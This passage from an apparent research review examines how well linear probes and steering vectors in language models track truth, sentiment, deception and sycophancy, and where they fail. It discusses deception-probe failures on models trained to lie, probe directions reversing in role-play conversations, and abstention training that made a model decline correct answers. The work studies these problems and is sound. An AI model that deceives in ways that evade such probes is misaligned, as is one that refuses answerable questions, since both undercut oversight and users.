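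A real probe can make many such corrections. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, a unit push along directions near the probe end moved the hidden state only 0.25 to 0.46 units along the mean difference. To test whether this explains the difference in steering, they assumed that only movement along the mean difference affects behaviour. They then used the angles between directions and the disturbance each caused to predict how the steering effect would vary along the family. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma, a direction near the best probe had nearly twice the predicted effect.

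### Steering with equal disturbance

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family of directions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one layer a little before the middle of each model. They estimated each direction's effect at the same level of disturbance, measured as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They set that level to the disturbance that the mean difference caused at a fixed low strength.

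For truthfulness, they used half of the TruthfulQA questions to compute the directions and the other half to test them. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and measured whether steering made words such as "great" more likely than words such as "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

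The best detectors had λ close to τ, the average variance of a single number in the hidden state among examples with the same label. Their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In the invented example, τ is 1 and the best detector has λ = 0, but in practice researchers must estimate Σ_W from limited data, so some smoothing helps. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference.

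For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answer gap only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, and no direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111% of its effect), and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% stronger than the mean difference.

Part of the contrast between truthfulness and sentiment came from differences between the probe's texts and the steering prompts. For sentiment, the probe's texts contained up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished closing sentence. The truthfulness prompts included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same form of text for probing and steering, the results changed considerably. The table gives the effect of the direction at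 λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Model | Truthfulness, different texts | Truthfulness, matched texts | Sentiment, different texts | Sentiment, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21% | 29% | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen | 25% | 19% | 79% | 34% |
| Gemma | 64% | 130% | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best sentiment detectors also moved, as far as 32τ in Llama, so the gap between the best detector and the mean difference was probably smaller than it appears in the last column.

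The 130% for Gemma is the clearest exception to the rule that the mean difference steers better. Removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by about two-thirds, and the direction near the best probe then had the larger effect. A direction slightly further toward the mean difference did better still. But in all six combinations of model and property, the best steering directions were nearer the mean difference than the best detectors were.

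The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property when the original experiment was repeated at ten layers of each model. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no useful effect. The test compared the range of directions that steered about equally well with the range that detected the property about equally well. It counted a success if the steering range lay further toward the mean difference, even if the two ranges overlapped, but in 55 of the 59 successes they did not. The pattern also held when the hidden state was rotated toward a direction instead of having the direction added to it, in the four cases where rotation could cause enough disturbance for a comparison. The pattern was weaker for a third property, whether the model could answer a question at all, because the probe steered about as well as the mean difference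 in two of the three models.

Detection and steering also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's, then used the map to transfer the directions. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC that the receiving model's own probe had. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and its share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes a slightly degraded probe look closer to the original than it is, but the probe still kept the larger share in 9 of the 12 comparisons on a scale without a ceiling. So a vector that steers one model may do much less in another, even when a property can be detected in similar ways in both.

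These experiments measured a change in probabilities, and most did not check whether the model's answer changed. Steering with the mean difference widened the truthfulness gap by 0.33 to 0.60 at the fixed budget, which multiplies the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false answer by roughly 1.4 to 1.8. That would correct the model's answer only if the two were already close in probability. The directions and the test questions also both came from TruthfulQA, so the directions may partly reflect peculiarities of that benchmark.

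### Judgment without behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio measured how steering changed both a model's judgment of a text and what the model wrote. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three properties: deception, sycophancy, and whether a situation is high-stakes, meaning that mistakes could have serious consequences. They computed directions by logistic regression and by mean difference, combined the tokens of each text in several ways, and steered five neighbouring layers at once.

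To measure judgment, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, such as an honest reply, and asked whether the assistant had been deceptive. They steered only the transcript's tokens, then took the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which we can call D. The reported effect is

(D for steered honest transcripts − D for honest transcripts) / (D for deceptive transcripts − D for honest transcripts)

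An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that it made the model judge honest transcripts to be as deceptive, on average, as the deceptive ones. To measure behaviour, the model was steered while it wrote its own replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10.

Logistic regression averaged over tokens was the best detector on unfamiliar kinds of text, with AUROCs of 0.72 for deception and 0.77 for high stakes. The equivalent mean difference scored 0.68 and 0.74. The mean difference had the larger effect on judgment, which agrees with the earlier studies. The next table shows its results at the highest strength, twice the distance between the class averages.

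| Test material | AUROC | Effect on judgment | Behaviour rating, unsteered to steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same reply under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Deception: role-played scenarios | 0.65 | 0.35 | 6.7 to 6.7 |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| High stakes: prompts like the training data | 0.96 | 1.57 | 4.1 to 7.5 |

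In the real conversations, steering made the model judge low-stakes exchanges to be more serious than the average high-stakes one, but its replies were hardly more urgent. This resembles the fluoride trial, in which bone density rose but spinal fractures did not fall. The model's judgment is a more informative surrogate than the probe score, because later layers process the altered hidden states before the model answers. A change in that judgment can therefore show that steering altered something the model uses, but the model may use it to classify a conversation without using it to decide how to reply.

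In the first deception test, the mean-difference direction detected deceptive contexts almost perfectly, but steering along it had little effect on judgment or behaviour. The logistic-regression direction had an AUROC of 0.97 on the same material, and steering along it moved judgment slightly the wrong way.

The resemblance to a failed biomarker is limited. In a drug trial, the surrogate and the outcome are measured in the same patients under the same treatment. Here the treatments differed, because one measure came from steering a finished transcript and the other from steering a prompt and every new token. Each behaviour rating also averages only 24 replies, too few to rule out modest effects. Behaviour did change substantially on the high-stakes prompts that resembled the training data, although the steered replies were somewhat less coherent.

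Sycophancy reversed the usual pattern. The mean difference at the last token of the reply detected it best, but the direction with the steadiest effect on judgment came from a logistic-regression probe that learned which tokens to weight. Bajwa and Poesio think this may be because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the difference. They did not steer along the last-token direction, so the reversal may reflect which directions they tried. The probes may also have partly detected replies that echoed the user, whether or not the user was right.

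Steering toward sycophancy also produced the sharpest disagreement between the behaviour and judgment measures. On arithmetic questions, steering along the token-averaged mean difference at a strength of 1 raised the behaviour rating from 1.0 to 9.4. The effect on judgment was −0.92, meaning the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2 on a 10-point scale. At a strength of 2, the replies were completely incoherent and the sycophancy rating returned to 1.0, so testing only strengths of 0 and 2 would have missed the effect on behaviour.

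Claude Haiku 4.5 rated all the outputs for behaviour and coherence, and Bajwa and Poesio did not compare its ratings with human ratings. The judge may have scored broken text unreliably, which matters most for the sycophancy result. All the experiments started from prompts or transcripts without the behaviour. Developers would more often want to suppress a behaviour the model already shows, and steering might work better or worse for that.

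### Evidence that learned directions change answers

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which scored the answers models wrote. The researchers learned a correctness direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered six models on the remaining 617. As controls, they added random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one. They varied the steering strength from −5 to 5, and at 5 the added vector was about a quarter as long as the average hidden state.

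Qwen2-7B answered 56% of the questions wrongly without steering. Steering away from correctness raised the error rate to 61%, and steering toward it lowered the rate to 52%, a range of 9.1 percentage points. The controls moved the error rate by less than one point. The table gives the improvement between steering strengths of −5 and 5 for all six models, with the AUROC of a probe at the same layer.

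| Model | AUROC | Learned direction | Random | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.94 | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.91 | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction had a positive effect in every model and always did better than the controls, which would be unlikely if it had nothing to do with the answers. But the figure of 9.1 points for six models in the paper's abstract overstates how consistent the effect was. In Gemma, both controls raised the error rate by more than the learned direction lowered it. With 617 questions, a simple comparison of two error rates can't distinguish effects below about 5.5 points from chance, and the three smallest effects are below that. Comparing the same questions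 with and without steering might give a more precise estimate.

The practical benefit is also smaller than the range suggests. A developer would compare steering with no steering, and steering reduces Qwen2-7B's errors by about 4 points.

Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. When they compared this method with a language model's verdicts on 300 answers, agreement was low. Steering could change an answer's vocabulary without making it more accurate, so the true effects may be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

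The experiment also doesn't show whether a probe's weights or the mean difference works better. The main text describes the steering vector as the probe's weights, but according to the appendix, the replications used partial least squares, a method that finds directions along which the hidden states vary with the label. With two classes, the first direction it finds is the mean difference, apart from any rescaling of the individual numbers. The results are therefore good evidence that some learned directions influence answers, but weaker evidence for steering along a probe.

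### What a high AUROC justifies

A probe's AUROC is a poor guide to which layer will respond best to steering, although a high AUROC justifies using the probe to rank similar texts and is a good reason to try steering at that layer. In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best truthfulness AUROC was 0.96 at layer 14 and 0.94 at layer 28, near the end of the model. Steering along the mean-difference direction widened the answer gap by 0.33 at layer 14 but only 0.01 at layer 28, even though the budget for disturbance was almost five times larger at layer 28. The best direction they found at layer 28 did little better. The answer may be largely fixed by that point, so the information is easy to read but has little influence.

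A direction with a low AUROC can still steer well. Gemma's mean-difference direction had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness, not far above chance, yet in the original experiment it steered better than the probe with an AUROC of 0.97.

AUROC was also a poor predictor of which models would respond to steering in Cho and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B had the same AUROC, but steering had more than three times as large an effect in Llama. Across the six models, the correlation between AUROC and the effect of steering was about −0.2. Six models with similar AUROCs aren't enough to rule out a relation, but these results give no reason to choose a steering vector by its AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker recommend checking how well a probe direction steers before using it, and Bajwa and Poesio's results are a reason to test it on the model's own replies as well as its judgments.

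## Could the probe be reading wording, format or context instead of truth?

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting truth, because training favors anything in the hidden state that correlates with the label. If the true sentences in a dataset share some feature of wording or format, the probe can learn that feature instead. Researchers have repeatedly found such shortcuts since 2023. Better training data has removed some of them, and a few probes still work on tests that most methods fail. But even a carefully fitted truth direction can reverse during a conversation.

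### How a probe learns a shortcut

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the problem with an example from image recognition. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every photograph of a camel shows sand, a classifier can score perfectly by using only the colour and texture of the ground. It may then mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

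A probe can separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth if the two sets also differ in some other way. One dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* consists of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The true sentences pair names that often occur together in ordinary text, and most of the false ones don't, so a probe could do well by detecting how closely the names are associated. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a sentence's truth and the log-probability the model gave it was 0.85. For negated sentences it was −0.63, because a sentence like "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though its names often occur together.

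Suppose a model's hidden states consisted of two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and one for association (2 or −2). Computing the mean difference from the affirmed sentences alone gives (2, 4), while using all four sentences gives (2, 0).

| Sentence | Hidden state | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
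| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first direction has an AUROC of 1 on affirmed sentences and 0 on negated ones. Steering along it moves a hidden state twice as far along association as along truth. If later layers use association to predict the next word, steering would make the model more likely to write whatever usually goes with the subject, whether or not it is true.

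### Early criticisms

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that real probes fail this way. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA-30B, training them on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions and testing them on a subject left out of training. They then tested the classifiers on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover three late layers of the model.

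| Subject tested | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the affirmed version of every test statement, along with negated statements about the other subject. Even so, accuracy was only slightly better than chance. These classifiers were small neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe, so linear probes might not fail as badly. But the classifiers had generalised well to new subjects, which had seemed good evidence that they detected truth.

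Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that more data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those statements tend to share other properties. A probe might learn "true and easily verified online", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community", and score as well on the test as one that learned truth. Where a label is wrong, a probe that tracks common belief could even score better than one that tracks truth. For example, one of the datasets included the statement that humans have five senses, labeled as true.

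Accurate probabilities also don't show that a probe has found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. They argue, citing the philosopher Harding, that a pattern in the hidden state represents truth only if the model uses it for its task. Steering also relies on the model using the pattern.

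Contrast-Consistent Search, the method that Burns and colleagues had developed to find knowledge without labels, has a different weakness. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its opposite are confident and add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can meet these conditions perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both penalties are then zero:

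consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews labelled positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They tested Contrast-Consistent Search alongside two standard methods that look for the main pattern in the hidden states. All three fell to chance at identifying the review's sentiment. The standard methods mostly sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes, some with 100% accuracy.

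A more realistic distraction had the same effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which suggests that a user's opinion could also mislead a probe. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the proposed answer.

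In another experiment, Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes repeated her wrong answers on texts about companies while classifying other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The two standard methods classified most of the company texts correctly.

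Burns had argued that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model must represent what many different people believe in order to predict text from the internet. Their experiments show that logical consistency alone cannot pick out truth, but not how many truth-like features there are. The criticism applies less directly to probes trained with labels. Logistic regression worked well in all these experiments because the labels matched the sentiment of the review and not the random word or Alice's opinion. Labels help to exclude a spurious feature only if the training data contain cases where the label and the feature disagree.

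### Training on statements and their opposites

Later researchers therefore added such cases. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations. This improved accuracy on other datasets, largely because the probes could now classify negated Spanish–English translations. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements also helped, although the test sentences had quite different structures. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on these number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the ordinary translations. Number comparisons and translations share little wording, so the probes had probably found something more general.

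Marks and Tegmark could also rule out a simple preference for plausible text. Their probe for probable text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones, while the truth probes did not. Truth also seemed to become easier to separate from other features as models grew. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. All the training statements were simple and uncontroversial, however, so the experiments could not distinguish truth from common belief.

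Removing a spurious feature did not reliably improve steering. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect of the mean-difference vector on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 means the model labels them TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on the same translations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition made almost no difference. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. A researcher who chose the training data by probe accuracy would have ended up with a much weaker steering vector for the smaller model.

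Bürger and colleagues, whose probe reached 94% accuracy on simple statements, offered an explanation for the failures on negation. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. A probe trained only on affirmed statements can fit a line in that space that fails on negated ones. Their method uses both dimensions. *Truth is Universal*, a summary of the work, reports that logistic regression detected lies in realistic scenarios with 79% accuracy and Contrast-Consistent Search with 73%. It lists longer contexts among the unsolved problems.

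### Benchmarks that reveal the answer

The way a benchmark presents its answers can also introduce a spurious feature. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They ran all 22 on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a smaller selection on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

In four of the datasets, the prompt already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the model only reads them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that measures how similar the hallucinated answer's wording is to the reference answer's, using nothing from inside the model. It still reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions, and 0.89 on a set of legal questions.

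An equally high AUROC from a probe on HaluEval is therefore no evidence that the probe detects anything about the model's knowledge. It also doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording, since two methods can succeed for different reasons, and the baseline has access to a reference answer that a detector would normally lack. In a second, more direct test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and the AUROC of DRIFT, a probe they had designed, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

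The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain freely generated answers. The table compares four of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no access to the model | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Comparing ten sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
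| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The results on HaluBench are encouraging. Two supervised probes each reached 0.91 and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, which came from several developers and ranged from 4 to 72 billion parameters. One was a version of the probe that Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised in 2023. Most of the other methods scored below 0.70, though a few reached 0.80 or more.

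But the probes' advantage over the text baseline is smaller than *PARALLAX* suggests. Its main discussion describes the baseline as no better than chance on freely generated answers, but in its results the baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench. The two probes therefore beat it by about 0.14, not 0.41. An automated judge also supplied the HaluBench labels, so the probes may partly predict which answers that judge rejects.

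On RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents and human experts mark the errors, both probes did slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that none of their methods significantly beat chance there, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 they report for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The poor results for the two leading probes are not in doubt. An error on RAGTruth is a departure from the documents, which may affect the hidden state differently from a mistaken belief about the world.

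The DRIFT probe also transferred poorly between datasets. Of 30 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, only two gave an AUROC above 0.60. The best was 0.73, for training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. Training on RAGTruth and testing on HaluBench gave 0.31, which means the probe misranked more than two-thirds of the pairs of one hallucinated and one reliable answer. Steering HaluBench answers toward that probe's "reliable" end would move them toward states more typical of hallucinations.

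Hussain and Kantarcioglu warn that a system that detects errors and steers away from them could similarly have the opposite of its intended effect if its probe was trained on supplied answers. They suggest that DRIFT's weights could also serve as a steering vector. The transfer results are a reason to test such a vector on every type of question a developer would use it for.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

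In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction can reverse even when the test questions stay the same. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They wrote yes-or-no questions about the model itself and about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The right answer was "yes" for half of the questions. For each question, they gave the model both possible answers in turn and saved the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic-regression probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

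To summarise how well the direction separates the answers to a set of questions, they used a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe, on balance, scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

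Lampinen and colleagues first tested a conversation in which a user announced "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example questions with reversed answers. With no earlier conversation, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out questions. The announcement weakened the separation, and after the examples the non-factual answers scored higher than the factual ones. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed similar reversals, with noisier results.

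The direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. Gemma answered only 12% of the general questions correctly on opposite day, so the new direction had to separate factual from non-factual answers even when the model was mostly giving wrong ones. This is the same remedy as training on negated statements.

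It did not prevent further reversals. The researchers replayed two scripted conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The direction still separated the answers to general questions by roughly the same amount, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. The model's own answers changed too:

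| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

A probe checked only on general facts would have seemed reliable throughout both conversations. It would also have hidden the model's errors on the topic under discussion, because the direction reversed there and wrong answers scored as factual. The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, but the direction also reversed for chakras, where the answers are less disputable.

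Lampinen and colleagues varied the setting to find out what causes the reversal. It also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange where the model criticised its earlier replies undid much, but not all, of the change.

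Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the direction barely changed for questions on that subject. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. Of the smaller models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

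Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, in which the model's hidden states adapt to the part it is playing and its underlying knowledge need not change. This fits well with the switching during the argument and with the weak effect of stories, which present their content as fiction without asking the model to act it out. But the experiments do not identify the mechanism, and a direction that changes with the model's role is an unreliable guide to truth whatever the cause.

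The main probe reads the hidden state after the answer has appeared, which is too late to influence it, so Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe for the steering experiment. They trained it on the token before the answer, to predict whether the factual answer was "yes" or "no". With no earlier conversation, steering along this second probe's direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

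This is direct evidence that the same vector can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, but it does not show that steering along the main factuality direction would also reverse. The steering pushed the model toward "yes" whether or not that was correct, so it did not make the model more truthful even when it worked as expected.

The study covers only a few concepts and a few conversations. The conversations were chosen because they were likely to produce large changes, so ordinary ones may cause smaller changes or none. Lampinen and colleagues also note that asking a question might itself alter the role the model is playing. Still, a developer cannot assume that a vector tested on isolated questions will have the same effect in a long exchange.

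### Which texts a probe is valid for

A surrogate endpoint may be valid in one group of patients and not in another. Similarly, a probe may be valid only for the kinds of text on which researchers tested it. Its AUROC on short, affirmative statements is evidence of how well it works on similar statements, but may not predict its performance on negated sentences, answers drawn from documents or the end of a long conversation. A conversation can move beyond the tested kinds of text within a few messages, while the steering vector stays the same.

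A probe's score also depends on how researchers produce the dishonest text. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on data in which the context alone made a reply deceptive. Four of them scored above 0.95 on new scenarios of the same kind, but none of the five scored above 0.71 when the replies themselves differed.

*Did you lie?* compares models that lie because a prompt tells them to with 13 models trained to lie. When the lying was prompted, detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Prompted lies are easy to produce in large numbers, so they are convenient for testing a truth direction. But a developer worried about a model that has learned to deceive during training would need to test the direction on such models.

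## Could the direction carry the model's own errors?

Even without a shortcut in the training texts, a probe can mislead because the model itself is wrong. A model that has learned a false association may have similar hidden states when it recalls that association and when it recalls a fact. A direction fitted to those states may track how readily the model recalls an answer, or its confidence in the answer, instead of whether the answer is true. Steering along that direction could leave the most confident errors in place.

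### Truth, belief, confidence and labels

A "knowledge" direction might track whether an answer is true, whether the model would give it, how sure the model is, or whether the people who labelled the training data thought it was correct. These usually agree, but the invented cases below show how they can differ.

| Question and proposed answer | Is it true? | Would the model give it? | Is the model sure of its own answer? | Did labellers mark it correct? |
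|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama's birthplace: Chicago | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of human senses: five | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Father of a little-known painter: the right name, by a guess | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No two columns match, but a probe cannot learn to tell two columns apart if they always agree in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing".

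Belief is hard to define for a language model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats an answer as the model's belief if the ordinary assistant gives it consistently in five attempts, with no incentive to lie. It then discards the questions on which that answer is wrong. This makes sense for testing lie detectors, but it removes every case in which the model is sincerely mistaken.

A probe's output is also not necessarily a degree of belief. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out that an output of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the statement. They also test statements about invented places, which a model has no basis for judging. A probe with only two classes must label these statements true or false, and often does so with high confidence.

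### Errors that the model recalls like facts

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by how the model produced them. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

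They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the error then relied heavily on what the model had learned about that person. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations. For example, a model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together in its training text. If it has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it might guess that she was born in Portland. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

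When a model recalls a fact, its early layers build up information about the subject, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token strongly changed the predictions for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but changed them much less for unassociated hallucinations. Blocking attention produced the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence because they had used attention to sort the errors.

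They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, along with two measures that don't use hidden states.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

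For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. Each probe was trained on 1,000 examples of the error it was meant to detect, so training on the wrong kind of error doesn't explain the gap. Page views alone predicted unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did, which suggests that the probes mainly detected whether the model had learned much about the person.

Associated hallucinations are also more common on familiar subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed people and 1% of its answers about the least-viewed, where 94% were unassociated hallucinations. A probe tested mostly on obscure people would therefore seem more reliable than it would be on the subjects users ask about most.

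Training the model to decline such questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced them to only 33%.

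Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states reflect mainly recall rather than truth. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The last-token probe used only the final layer, while other studies have read truth more easily from the middle layers. The questions were all about one of four facts about a person.

The experiments did not include steering, but the results suggest a risk. Llama's unassociated hallucinations outnumbered its associated ones five to one, so a direction fitted to all of its right and wrong answers would mostly separate recall from guessing. Steering toward the "right" end would move hidden states toward those typical of recall, which the hidden states of associated hallucinations already resemble.

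### Steering toward "unknown"

In the PopQA experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 questions and a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". They recorded the model's most probable answer, sampled five more, and sorted the questions by the results. They then steered toward "unknown", with the strength set to disturb neutral text by a fixed amount. The table lists Llama, Qwen and Gemma in that order.

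| Group | Definition | Number of questions | Rise in abstentions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | First answer right | 845, 472, 644 | 7, 3, 1 |
| Uncertain errors | First answer wrong, none of the six right, first answer repeated at most twice | 180, 123, 328 | 44, 30, 18 |
| Confident errors | First answer wrong, none of the six right, first answer repeated at least four times | 259, 83, 576 | 5, 4, 2 |

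Steering cost few correct answers, but in Gemma, which made more confident errors than uncertain ones, most wrong answers remained.

The direction may have had so little effect on confident errors partly because of how Sadeghi and Becker computed it. They took the mean difference between questions with no right answer among the six and questions with at least one. But the models had abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions in the first group, so the vector mostly separates questions on which the model abstains from questions it can answer correctly. Confident errors are also in the first group, even though the model behaves on them as it does when it is right. Sadeghi and Becker did not try a direction computed from wrong answers alone.

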